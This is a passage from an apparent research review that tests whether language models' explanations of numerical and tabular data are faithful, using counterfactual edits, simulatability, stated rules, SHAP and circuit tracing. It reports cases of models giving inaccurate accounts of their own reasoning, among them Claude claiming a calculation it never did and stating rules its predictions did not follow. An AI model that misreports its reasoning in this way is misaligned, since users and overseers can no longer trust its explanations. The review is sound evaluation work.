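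This makes Llama's low scores hard to interpret. In GLOBEM at the third level, its open-prompt score of 0.016 is about a quarter of an item per explanation, so at least about three quarters of those explanations must have had no marks. Zhu and colleagues describe Llama as more conservative and closer to the observed record. They may be right. In one example they print, Llama lists a student's activity, mood and six hours of sleep, calls the sleep lower than usual and assigns no cause, which is what a careful reader would want. But a very small model given a much longer block of data might also repeat it without interpretation or lapse into generalities, and either response could score close to zero. Zhu and colleagues don't report how long the explanations were or how many readings they cited, so we can't tell from the scores which happened.

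### Hedging is not grounding

Zhu and colleagues argue that a phrase like "may suggest stress" can still go beyond the data if nothing in the record bears on stress. The hedge makes the writer sound less certain, but the reader is still left with stress as the explanation. It would be better to write that sleep was 4.0 hours and that the record doesn't show why.

The bounded prompt may encourage the weaker kind of sentence. It tells the model not to propose causes it can't trace to the data, but also to use phrases such as "may suggest" when the evidence is sparse. A model can easily follow the second instruction while breaking the first. The prompt also forbids claims that one thing caused another "unless both X and Y are observed in the data." Both can appear in the data without one causing the other, so a model could obey this rule and still be flagged for treating an association as a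 cause.

In one StudentLife case, Llama received the bounded prompt and data for a day with very little activity and 13.86 hours of sleep. It wrote that the reason for the low activity could not be determined conclusively, but still suggested several reasons. Claude marked five items, including overstated certainty.

The models probably scored lower under the bounded prompt partly because they left out some unsupported claims. Zhu and colleagues found that the prompt reduced causal and diagnostic marks most consistently and confidence marks less so. Better hedging alone would have produced the reverse pattern, although it could have lowered scores by as much. In the invented example, changing "because of" to "may suggest" removes two marks, or 0.125, which is more than the prompt's average effect.

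Readers can't rely on hedges to identify the weak claims either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined models' answers to questions, some of which lacked the context needed to answer them. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0 percent versus 40.2 percent), but 75.3 percent of the wrong answers had no hedge.

People may even prefer explanations that go beyond the data. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o explain the predictions of a separate program that uses household sensors to guess what someone is doing. They told GPT-4o not to add inferences that the data did not directly support. In one case the person was watching television, but the program predicted that they were taking medicine, based on hand movements and their presence in the dining room. GPT-4o wrote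 that the person was probably handling "a medicine bottle or a pill" and that the evidence strongly supported the prediction. A simpler system, given the same sensor events, mentioned only the hand gestures and the room.

Fiori and colleagues surveyed 247 people without particular experience in the field, who rated GPT-4o's explanations above those of the simpler system. The survey included only correct predictions, so the raters did not see explanations of incorrect ones, such as the prediction for the medicine bottle.

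## Changing the input to test the explanation

A counterfactual test can show whether the figures affected the model's answer, which checking the explanation against its table can't do. The tester edits the input and observes whether the answer or the explanation changes as it should.

### The test step by step

Suppose a model sees the invented five-day table, answers that the person shows signs of depression, and gives the 4.0 hours of sleep on day 3 as the main reason. The test has five steps:

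1. Record the answer and the explanation.
2. Change the value that the model called decisive, here from 4.0 hours to 7.1, and leave everything else alone.
3. Give the model the edited table in a new conversation. If its first answer is still in view, it may simply stick to it.
4. Run both versions many times, since the same table can produce different answers.
5. Compare how often the model answers yes to each version, and read the new explanations. If the model still writes about a short night that is no longer in the table, the explanation fails whatever happens to the answer.

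The repeats are essential because a model's answer can flip between runs even if the tester has changed nothing. If a model answers yes to a table 90 percent of the time, two runs will give different answers 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

With 30 runs of each version, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the input | Yes answers out of 30 |
|---|---|
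| Original table | 27 |
| Day 3 sleep changed from 4.0 to 7.1 hours | 9 |
| Day 4 sleep changed from 7.2 to 7.1 hours | 26 |
| A comma removed from the instructions | 28 |

The edit to day 3 cuts the yes rate from 90 to 30 percent, while the last two edits, the controls, move it by about 3 points each. The short night therefore did influence the answer, as the model claimed. If removing the comma had also cut the rate to 30 percent, the tester would have learned only that the model is unstable.

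How large a difference is large enough? If two batches of n runs have the same true yes rate p, their observed rates will differ 19 times out of 20 by no more than about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.5, this is 25 points with 30 runs and 44 points with ten, so a tester who runs each version only ten times will miss all but the strongest influences.

### Planted hints and unstable answers

Researchers have often run such tests with planted hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and a team at Anthropic in 2025 added hints that pushed a model toward a certain answer, then checked whether the model acknowledged them. Testers can remove a hint to find out whether it affected the answer.

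Hints have become less useful as a test because newer models increasingly resist them. Results with hints may also be a poor guide to ordinary questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that a training method from Hase and Potts gained 35 points in the hint setting but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a model's answers change between runs and with trivial changes in punctuation, and this objection applies to every edit of the input. They add that the explanations vary too, and that asking for an explanation can itself make a model's answers less accurate. They want testers to measure this variation instead of treating a single run as definitive. Testers can measure random variation by repeating runs, and sensitivity to wording by making control edits.

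Karvonen and colleagues show that this can work, though on chat prompts rather than tables of readings. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 responses and gave the wrong range for the numbers that line would produce. When the researchers' system renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

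They counted a claim about an edit as true only if the behavior's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as false only if it changed by 15 or less. When a second system made each edit again from a short description, about 90 percent of the claims held up. However, these claims had already been filtered for having a concrete cause, and the behaviors had to occur in at least 30 percent of responses to begin with. A model's guess about someone's mood may be less stable than these behaviors.

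The tester has to change linked values together, because repeats and controls don't help if the edited table is impossible. If a tester changes 1,402 minutes of sitting still to 900 in the Washington data but leaves the 38 minutes of movement alone, the two no longer add up to a full day, and the model may react to that. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found similar faults when they applied an earlier automatic editing method to medical records. The method produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

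Three edits can show whether the low step count on day 3 is masking the effect of the short night. Correcting the sleep alone might leave 25 yes answers out of 30, correcting the steps alone might leave 24, and correcting both might leave only 6. Those results would mean that either reading alone was enough for a yes, and that the model wasn't wrong to cite the short night.

### Testing generic text with other people's tables

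A tester can edit a decisive value only if the model's explanation identifies one. An explanation such as "Changes in sleep can affect mood" doesn't identify any value. Two other designs can test explanations like this, and both require tables from several people.

In a swap test, the tester replaces the whole table with another person's and runs the model again. If the two explanations are interchangeable, the text hardly depended on the data. Two explanations of the same table will also differ somewhat, so the tester needs to check whether swapping tables changes the content more than rerunning the model on the same table does.

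In a simpler version that doesn't use the model, the tester compares the first explanation with the second person's table and counts the sentences that become false.

A matching test gives a score. A judge, either a person or another model, reads one explanation and k tables and picks the table that the explanation describes. Guessing succeeds 1/k of the time. With four tables and 40 explanations, a judge who only guesses will get about 10 right. Getting 16 right would happen by luck only about 3 times in 100, so it would be good evidence that the explanations contain something specific, but not that they contain much. If a share s of them identify their table with certainty and the judge guesses on the rest, then

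accuracy = s + (1 − s)/k, and s = (accuracy − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k).

If 16 of 40 answers are correct, accuracy is 0.40 and s is 0.20, so only one explanation in five would be specific enough to identify the person.

The score depends heavily on the set-up. A single copied figure is enough to find the right table, so GPT-4's response about the student with 55,755 steps would be easy to match even though its conclusion is generic. It would make sense to run the test twice, once with the full text and once with the figures and dates blanked out. The other tables should also come from people who got the same answer from the model, or that answer alone will narrow the choice.

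A correct match doesn't make an explanation accurate or faithful. For example, "Sleep was shortest on day 3, at 3.0 hours" misquotes the invented table, but most judges would still match it to that table.

### Asking the model what would flip its answer

A model can also produce a counterfactual itself. If it predicts that a patient is at high risk of heart disease, a clinician might ask what would change the prediction, and the model might reply that it would have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure were 110. Anyone with access to the model can check this claim about its behavior.

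In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked thousands of such claims. They built data sets of 1,920 people, 1,600 houses and 1,936 heart patients. Each set contained every combination of values for a few attributes, which for the people were age and education level. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about every case, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000. The researchers could then look up whether a proposed change would flip the model's answer, and the smallest change that would.

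To measure the size of a change, they divided the change in each value by that value's full range and averaged the results. Blood pressure in the heart data runs from 110 to 180, so lowering it from 140 to 130 is a change of 10/70, or 0.14. If the other three values stay the same, the average is about 0.04. The average would be 1 if all four values moved from one end of their range to the other.

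The study tested seven models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1. The models could propose any change that would flip the answer in one condition, but had to propose the smallest such change in the other. The table gives averages over the seven models, calculated from the published results. "Overshoot" is how much larger the successful changes were than necessary.

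| Data set | Values supplied | Any change: worked | Any change: overshoot | Smallest change: worked | Smallest change: exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Age, education | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 18% |
| House prices | Area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 12% |
| Heart disease | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 14% |

The high success rates for "any change" are not very informative, because the models often changed far more than they needed to. To push a house's price above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the data in 46 percent of cases. That will nearly always work, but it doesn't show how large a house has to be before o3 changes its answer.

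When the models had to propose the smallest change, they usually proposed one that was too small. In the heart data, nearly three out of four such statements were false. The best result for any model on any data set was 67 percent, by Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the income data.

Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways and collected Llama's answers again. Of the changes that had failed originally, 91.4 percent failed under all 50 wordings, so random variation doesn't explain these failures. Weak arithmetic can't be the whole explanation either, since o3 and the DeepSeek models nearly always picked the closest of four candidates when the researchers tested them on distance alone.

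The researchers read 30 reasoning texts from the larger DeepSeek model. None included an explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer, and many were written as if some other model were making the decision. Telling the model to predict its own answer only slightly raised its success rate on house prices, from 21.4 to 23.3 percent.

This test is demanding because a model could correctly identify blood pressure as an influence on its answer and still be unable to give the exact reading at which the answer would change. The results are therefore strong evidence against trusting any threshold that a model states, but weaker evidence against explanations that only name the important values. The test was easier in another respect, because the models had only two to four values to deal with, while the Washington tables have 420.

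### Predicting the model's answers from its explanation

An explanation may be useful even if the model can't locate its own thresholds. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers on other inputs. Mayne and colleagues used it in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to make the strongest argument in favor of models' explanations.

They had 18 models answer questions about people or situations and explain their answers. An observer, which was another language model, then saw the original case, the answer and a second case that was slightly different, and predicted the answer to the second case. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The simulatability gain is

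gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

An observer that is already right 90 percent of the time can't improve by more than 10 points, so they also divided the gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without the explanation).

Suppose an observer predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 80 with them. The gain is 10 points, and the normalized gain is 10/30, or 33 percent, because the explanations reduced the number of errors by a third. An observer that went from 90 to 93 would gain only 3 points, but its normalized gain would be almost the same, at 30 percent.

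The explanations helped for all 18 models. The gains, averaged over five observers, ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0 to 36.5 percent when normalized. The second cases were mostly real records that differed from the first in one or two respects. Using real records avoids the impossible patients that automatic editing can create.

The test covers 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven data sets. Six of the data sets are tables about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who leave their jobs, income and bank marketing. All six include numerical measurements, but the researchers converted these into ranges or words before giving them to the models. For example, a patient in the diabetes data has "prediabetic glucose levels" and is "under 30 years old". The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about which people a self-driving car should hit, and it gives exact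 counts of those people.

The normalized gain was highest for diabetes, at 42.8 percent, and lowest for Moral Machines, at 6.0 percent. The diabetes data covered laboratory values and body measurements, but someone else had already interpreted the numbers. The experiment therefore doesn't test a model's own interpretation of numbers, such as which of 28 nights of sleep were short.

### How much of the gain is about the model itself?

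An explanation could help an observer without revealing why the model gave its answer, because it might just describe how any sensible reader would approach the case. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation |
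|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation helped the observer more than the other model's did in every family, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other model's explanation gave 88 to 95 percent of the same benefit, so most of what the observer learned was about the task or how language models in general respond to it. Only the remaining 5 to 12 percent is evidence that a model's explanation reflects its own particular reasons.

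The observers were also biased toward expecting the answer to change. When it stayed the same, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases, depending on the observer. Explanations of either kind reduced this to between 12 and 20 percent. The two strongest observers gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, so a well-informed reader may get less from the explanations than the averages suggest.

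*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar overlap between models on questions about written passages. The chain of thought of three small models improved an observer's predictions by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer improved them by only about 3 to 4.5. But Llama's chain of thought also improved predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself.

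The second question in their test was about the same passage as the first, which may have favored longer reasoning. In one example, the chain of thought already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention the office the second question asks about, which practically gives the observer the answer. Mayne and colleagues got the opposite ranking with Qwen models, whose explanations for users were more helpful than their much longer reasoning texts.

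Even explanations that help on average can mislead in some cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, between 5.8 and 15.1 percent of explanations, depending on the model, left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned over $50,000. It gave her occupation as the main reason and didn't mention race or marital status. But when the woman was Black and divorced and all other details were the same, it predicted that she did not earn over $50,000.

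This looks like a serious omission, but the evidence is only one answer to each case, so chance could have played a part. Two attributes also changed at once, so it is unclear which one mattered. Random variation limits how predictable a model can be. For Qwen3-32B, an observer that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of 77.8 percent, while the real observers reached 35.6 percent. Variation between runs therefore explains some of the shortfall, but well under half of it.

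### Explanations that come from experiments

Karvonen and colleagues instead used experiments to write the explanations. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behavior in thousands of responses, proposed causes and tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt before settling on an explanation. The researchers consider many of these explanations likely to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. They don't treat them as ground truth and rely only on the measured effect of each edit.

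They give no overall rate at which explanations pass such experiments. But their false claims are all causes that the investigating model considered promising enough to test, and that turned out to make little or no difference. Plausible causes are easy to propose, so an untested explanation could easily contain a false one.

They also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behavior. After training, the models predicted this much better than before, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the same conversation. Karvonen and colleagues then trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as that model predicted its own, so they found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage, but they tested ordinary written explanations rather than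 trained yes-or-no predictions.

Training models to write explanations worked less well. The new explanations helped weak observers predict the model's behavior but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were often wrong.

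## Comparing stated rules with the model's own predictions

Some explanations amount to a general rule, such as "answer yes if any night's sleep was under five hours." A tester can apply the rule to many cases and compare the results with the model's answers. Unlike a counterfactual test, this doesn't require editing the input. If the results and the answers often disagree, the model wasn't following the rule.

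In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) investigated why language models do badly at a standard machine-learning task, labeling new rows of numbers after seeing labeled ones. As part of this, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for both its predictions and the rule behind them. Claude had no tools, so it couldn't run code.

### Twenty patterns of dots

Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 20 tasks in which each row is a point on a plane, described by only two numbers. The points belong to two or more classes, which form a pattern such as concentric circles, stripes, spirals or a checkerboard. For each task, Claude received 160 labeled points and 40 unlabeled ones in a single request. It had to return 40 predictions, an explanation in words and a short Python formula for the rule.

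The formula is what makes the rule testable. For concentric circles, it might be (this one is invented)

x0² + x1² < 0.5,

which puts every point inside a certain circle in one class. The researchers worked out where each formula draws its boundary, then plotted the boundary and Claude's predictions over the true pattern.

| Claude's predictions | Claude's stated rule | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Match the data | Matches the data | 6 |
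| Match the data | Doesn't match | 4 |
| Don't match | Doesn't match | 10 |

Claude stated the wrong rule in 14 of the 20 tasks. A wrong rule can still faithfully describe how Claude made its predictions, so the clearest evidence of unfaithfulness comes from the four tasks in which its predictions were right but its rule was wrong.

### Right answers beside a wrong rule

Suppose that there are two classes and that Claude labels 38 of the 40 points correctly, but its stated rule would get only 24 right. If Claude had followed the rule, it would have made the rule's 16 mistakes. It made only two, so its predictions must differ from the rule on at least 14 points:

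fewest possible disagreements = |correct predictions − correct labels under the rule|.

Something other than the rule must have produced those labels.

This reasoning doesn't work when the stated rule and the predictions are both wrong. A model might mistake a ring for a straight split, label the points accordingly and report the straight split as its rule, which would be a faithful explanation. The rule and the predictions could also be wrong in unrelated ways. Garnelo and Czarnecki compared each with the true pattern but didn't report how often the two agreed. They could have checked this by running the formula on the same 40 points, but they used it only to draw the boundary. The ten tasks in which both failed may therefore include some faithful explanations.

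The six tasks in which both matched don't show that Claude's explanations are faithful either. Claude could recognize a ring and describe it correctly, yet label each new point based on the labeled points closest to it. A separate experiment suggests that it may do something like this. The researchers gave Claude 60 labeled points, had it label a grid of 400 more, and compared its labels with those from 252 conventional classifiers. The best match, a method that gives nearby points similar labels, agreed with Claude on 91.6 percent of the grid. Copying the label of the nearest labeled point agreed on 91.0 percent. This is weak evidence about how Claude works, because a correct rule would also give most points the same labels as their neighbors.

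If Claude does base its predictions on nearby points, it has no compact rule to report. Asked for a short formula in two coordinates, it practically had to make one up, although its explanation in words could still have described the real method. The order of the response may also matter. The researchers list the predictions before the explanation and the formula, and if Claude wrote them in that order, it produced the rule after making its predictions.

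The evidence is also limited. Garnelo and Czarnecki judged the matches by eye. They made only one request per task, so they couldn't measure how much the rules vary between runs. The predictions matched the data in only ten tasks, and the rule was wrong in four of those. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true rate of wrong rules could be from about 17 to 69 percent. The stated rules all come from Claude. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested a second model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, only on the grid, where its closest matches were also distance-based methods.

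### Copying a column and combining several

Real tables have more than two columns, so the same study also tested Claude on wider ones. In one experiment, the table included the correct answer as an extra column, so Claude only had to find and copy it. Claude scored at or near the maximum at most table widths, including 60 columns.

It did much worse when it had to combine columns. For this experiment, the researchers replaced the columns of 11 data sets with random weighted sums of the originals and varied how many there were. (The abstract mentions 31 data sets, but the results and the number of runs fit 11.) They scored each method as

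(accuracy − accuracy of always guessing the most common class) ÷ (best conventional accuracy − accuracy of always guessing the most common class),

so that 0 is no better than guessing and 1 equals the best conventional method on the original data. Eight conventional methods held steady or improved as the number of columns grew. Claude's score fell by an average of 0.009 per column, and from about 16 columns on, it was at or below 0 for most of the data sets.

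Another version of the test rules out the possibility that wide tables are simply harder problems. The researchers spread the two-number patterns over 4 to 64 columns, each a random mixture of the original two numbers. The extra columns added no information, and the conventional methods did at least as well as before, but Claude's accuracy still fell quickly. In the main data sets, rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at a time made almost no difference.

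So reading numbers and combining them are different abilities, at least for this model without tools. That may help explain how GPT-4 could cite ten exact readings in the Washington study and then draw a conclusion that would fit nearly anyone. The comparison is loose, since GPT-4 is a different model and the Washington prompt contained one student's month of data rather than many labeled cases. But checking the quoted figures tests only whether a model can read them, and judging depression requires combining them. A model could quote every figure correctly and still more or less guess whether someone is depressed. In some of its reasoning, Claude wrote that it was going to guess, which would be a more useful explanation than an invented rule.

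A correct answer may not come from the supplied numbers. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every example of one class from several well-known data sets and asked Claude to label the removed rows. A method that learns only from the examples would score zero, because it never predicts a class it hasn't seen. Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly for a breast cancer data set, and the researchers concluded that it had memorized the data. Claude might instead have noticed that the rows looked unlike the examples and given them the other label. If it did answer from memory, an explanation based on the measurements in the prompt would be unfaithful.

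### Shapley values

A model that uses 20 columns may not follow any rule that fits in one line. Researchers can still ask it which columns matter and compare its answer with a measure of each column's influence on its predictions. A common measure is the Shapley value, which was developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings according to each player's contribution.

Suppose a model uses two features, sleep and steps, to estimate the probability that someone is depressed. "Neither" means typical values replace both of the person's readings. The numbers are invented.

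| Readings supplied | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Sleep only | 50% |
| Steps only | 30% |
| Both | 80% |

The contribution of sleep depends on the order in which the readings arrive. If sleep comes first, it raises the estimate by 30 points, from 20 to 50. If it comes after steps, it adds 50, from 30 to 80. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

value of sleep = ½ × [(50 − 20) + (80 − 30)] = 40 points,

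value of steps = ½ × [(30 − 20) + (80 − 50)] = 20 points.

Together they account for the full 60-point rise. An explanation that attributes the rise mainly to the steps would therefore be wrong about this model, even if it sounds sensible.

Averaging over orders also helps when one reading masks another, as the low step count on day 3 could mask the short night. Suppose the estimate is 10 percent with neither reading and 90 percent with either or both. Removing just one reading leaves the estimate at 90 percent, but each has a Shapley value of 40 percentage points.

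Calculating Shapley values exactly requires an answer from the model for every combination of features, and twenty features have more than a million combinations. SHAP, a widely used method, therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

### Stated directions on financial tables

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used SHAP to check four small open models' claims about the effect of numerical features. The models estimated the chance that a Polish company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan or that a finance worker's license in Hong Kong would expire. Separately, the researchers asked the models whether each feature, given by name, would have a positive, neutral or negative impact on the task.

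They got a corresponding label from SHAP by correlating each feature's values with its SHAP values. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, one below −0.1 as negative and anything between as neutral. For instance, if higher profits lower a model's estimate of bankruptcy, the direction is negative. The table gives the share of features for which the stated direction agreed with SHAP, averaged over the three tasks. Choosing among the three labels at random would give 33 percent agreement.

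| Model | Direction only | Direction with a brief reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 28.9% | 37.2% |

Across all models and tasks, 69 of 188 stated directions (37 percent) agreed with SHAP. With a brief reason, 78 (41 percent) agreed. Qwen and Mistral each gave the wrong direction for the feature that most influenced its own bankruptcy estimates.

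This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question was about the feature's impact on "the classification task" and didn't mention the model's own estimates. The model also had no company's figures when it answered. A reply could be a reasonable statement about bankruptcy and still be wrong about how the model estimates it. The words "positive" and "negative" may also have caused confusion, because high profits are positive for a company but should have a negative effect on its estimated chance of bankruptcy. The results are better evidence about the models' general claims than about their explanations of particular answers.

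SHAP scores are also imperfect. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, warn that trivial changes in how a feature is encoded can drastically alter its importance score. AlMarri and colleagues sampled 250 rows per table and four orders per row, which took about 1.3 million model calls, and they caution that the scores may depend on these settings. Many of the bankruptcy features are also ratios that share a denominator, such as total assets, so replacing one with a typical value can create a company whose accounts are inconsistent. The scores can't be pure noise, though, because Gemma matched 27 of 47 directions when it gave reasons, and guessing would match about 16.

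AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models rely on words in the feature names, such as "cash" or "profit," and they propose replacing the names with neutral codes. The same could easily happen with wearable data, since a model can connect a column called "time_asleep" with depression without using any of its values.

### Removing one feature at a time

A simpler measure is to delete a column and see how much worse the model's predictions get. Li, Xu and Li (2025) did this in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, using nine models and 15 tables from medicine, finance and other fields. They ranked the columns by how much performance dropped without each one, then asked each model to rank them by importance for predicting the outcome.

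To compare the two rankings, they used Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1 and unrelated ones average about 0. If two rankings of four features differ only in that two neighbors have changed places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-4.1-mini both scored 0.8 on Iris, a data set with four measurements of each flower. A random ranking of the four measurements would score at least 0.8 one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders do.

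On an income table with 14 features, the correlations ranged from −0.54 for Mistral-7B to 0.55 for Gemma-4B, with 0.25 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and −0.02 for GPT-4.1-mini. None was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Li and colleagues take the negative correlations as evidence that models rely on features other than the stated ones.

For some models, however, the removal ranking may be close to random. GPT-4.1-mini's losses on the income table had a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it did about equally well whichever column was missing. A ranking based on such small differences mostly reflects noise, so even an accurate answer could score near zero. Measuring the loss in performance can also hide a column's influence. If deleting a column turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same and the column looks irrelevant. Columns can also mask one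 another, as in the Shapley example.

The results are more informative where the researchers add another ranking, based on how strongly each feature is associated with the true outcome in the data. These are the correlations for a diabetes table with eight features:

| Model | Stated ranking and effect of removal | Stated ranking and association in the data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 0.95 | −0.29 |
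| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.43 | 0.86 |

GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-8B ranked the features much as a statistician would from the data, but their own predictions showed no sign of depending on the features in that order. DeepSeek-Llama-8B's stated ranking was a very good guide to which features its own predictions depended on, though a poor guide to which features predict diabetes.

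The main results cover 18 combinations of model and table. In 11, including all eight for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the model's stated ranking of features was closer to the associations in the data than to the effects of removing features. These combinations are a selection from the full results, and many of the individual correlations are uncertain. Still, they suggest that a better-informed model may give a more convincing but no more faithful list of important features.

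### How Claude adds 36 and 59

All these tests use a model's answers as evidence of what it did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to examine the internal calculations Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found that one calculation roughly estimates the sum while another, running in parallel, determines its last digit, and the model combines the results. For example, if the rough estimate were between 88 and 97 and the last digit had to be 5, only 95 would fit.

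When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that this explanation differs from the model's actual calculation because the model learns to explain arithmetic from what people have written, but has to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. The same reason could also apply to the diabetes rankings, since people write a lot about what predicts diabetes.

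Comparing Claude's stated rule with its answer could not have shown that the explanation was unfaithful. Carrying the 1 also gives 95, and it matches the result of Claude's method on every sum that Claude gets right. In the dot experiment, such a case would count among the six tasks in which both the rule and the predictions matched the data. Internal evidence can reveal an unfaithful explanation even when the stated rule predicts every answer.

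Examining a model's internal computation can also support its explanation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, the researchers found signs of the intermediate step it described, taking the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one.

Researchers can test these findings by changing the model's internal state instead of its prompt. Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state before it names the capital.

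The method has serious limits. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trace the steps in a "replacement model," whose parts are easier to interpret but only approximate the original ones. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so a model may have done a calculation that the researchers can't find. In 2025, they needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, which is far shorter than a month of wearable data.

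## GPT-4, smaller models and later models

Some models may explain data better than others, and Englhardt and colleagues attributed this to model size. They read the chains of thought from their depression experiments and reported that GPT-4 discussed the figures, while smaller models "rarely incorporate analysis that relates specifically to the numerical values" and instead wrote generic statements about mental health.

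The only smaller model they name here is GPT-3.5. They don't report how many responses they read or how many were generic, so this is their impression rather than a measurement. They give no size for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI never published one. GPT-4 was also newer, so the difference could have come from its training rather than its size.

GPT-3.5 also answered "No" to every case. Because its answer never changed, there is no sign that it depended on the table, and it is hard to see how any figure there could have been the real reason for it. The explanation "Changes in sleep can affect mood" is generic, but a more specific one that cited the student's 4.0 hours of sleep would probably have been less faithful, because it would have attributed the answer to a reading that had no influence on it.

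GPT-4's answers could be just as uniform. When the researchers asked how severe the symptoms were, either as a PHQ-4 score from 0 to 12 or as a word from "none" to "severe", all three models always chose the middle of the range.

### Three cases out of 90

The test set for depression had 90 samples, half labeled "yes" and half "no". The table compares the language models with two conventional methods: a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, and Reorder, an earlier method for predicting depression from GLOBEM data. The intervals come from the usual formula for a 95 percent margin, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/90).

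| Method | Correct out of 90 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, with the columns explained | 55 | 61.1% | 51 to 71% |
| Reorder, 54 features | 53 | 58.9% | 49 to 69% |
| GPT-4 | 52 | 57.8% | 48 to 68% |
| Random forest | 48 | 53.3% | 43 to 64% |
| Reorder, 16 features | 46 | 51.1% | 41 to 61% |
| GPT-3.5, always "No" | 45 | 50.0% | |

Only PaLM 2's interval excludes 50 percent, the score expected from guessing, and its result is the best of several attempts. The researchers tried four prompts on each model, which makes eight results for PaLM 2 and GPT-4 together. A model that guessed would get 55 or more right about 2 percent of the time, but in eight independent attempts it would do so at least once about 17 percent of the time. (The eight attempts used the same cases, so this is only a rough guide.)

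PaLM 2 beat GPT-4 by three cases out of 90. Both models answered the same cases, so the fairest comparison uses only those that one got right and the other got wrong. The evidence for PaLM 2 would be strongest if there were only three such cases and it got all of them right. Three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four, so even then the difference could easily be luck. If the models differed on more cases, the evidence for PaLM 2 is weaker still.

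The balanced test set also differs from real use. About 34.8 percent of all complete GLOBEM samples would count as positive, so a program that always answered "No" would be right about 65 percent of the time on them. Englhardt and colleagues consider 61.1 percent accuracy far too low for screening patients.

PaLM 2 had the highest classification accuracy and GPT-4 cited the data correctly most often, but the accuracy results are too close to show that PaLM 2 was the better classifier. GPT-4's better use of figures brought no measurable advantage in classification. Accurate figures in an explanation therefore give readers little reason to trust the verdict more.

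### Adding the diagnostic criteria

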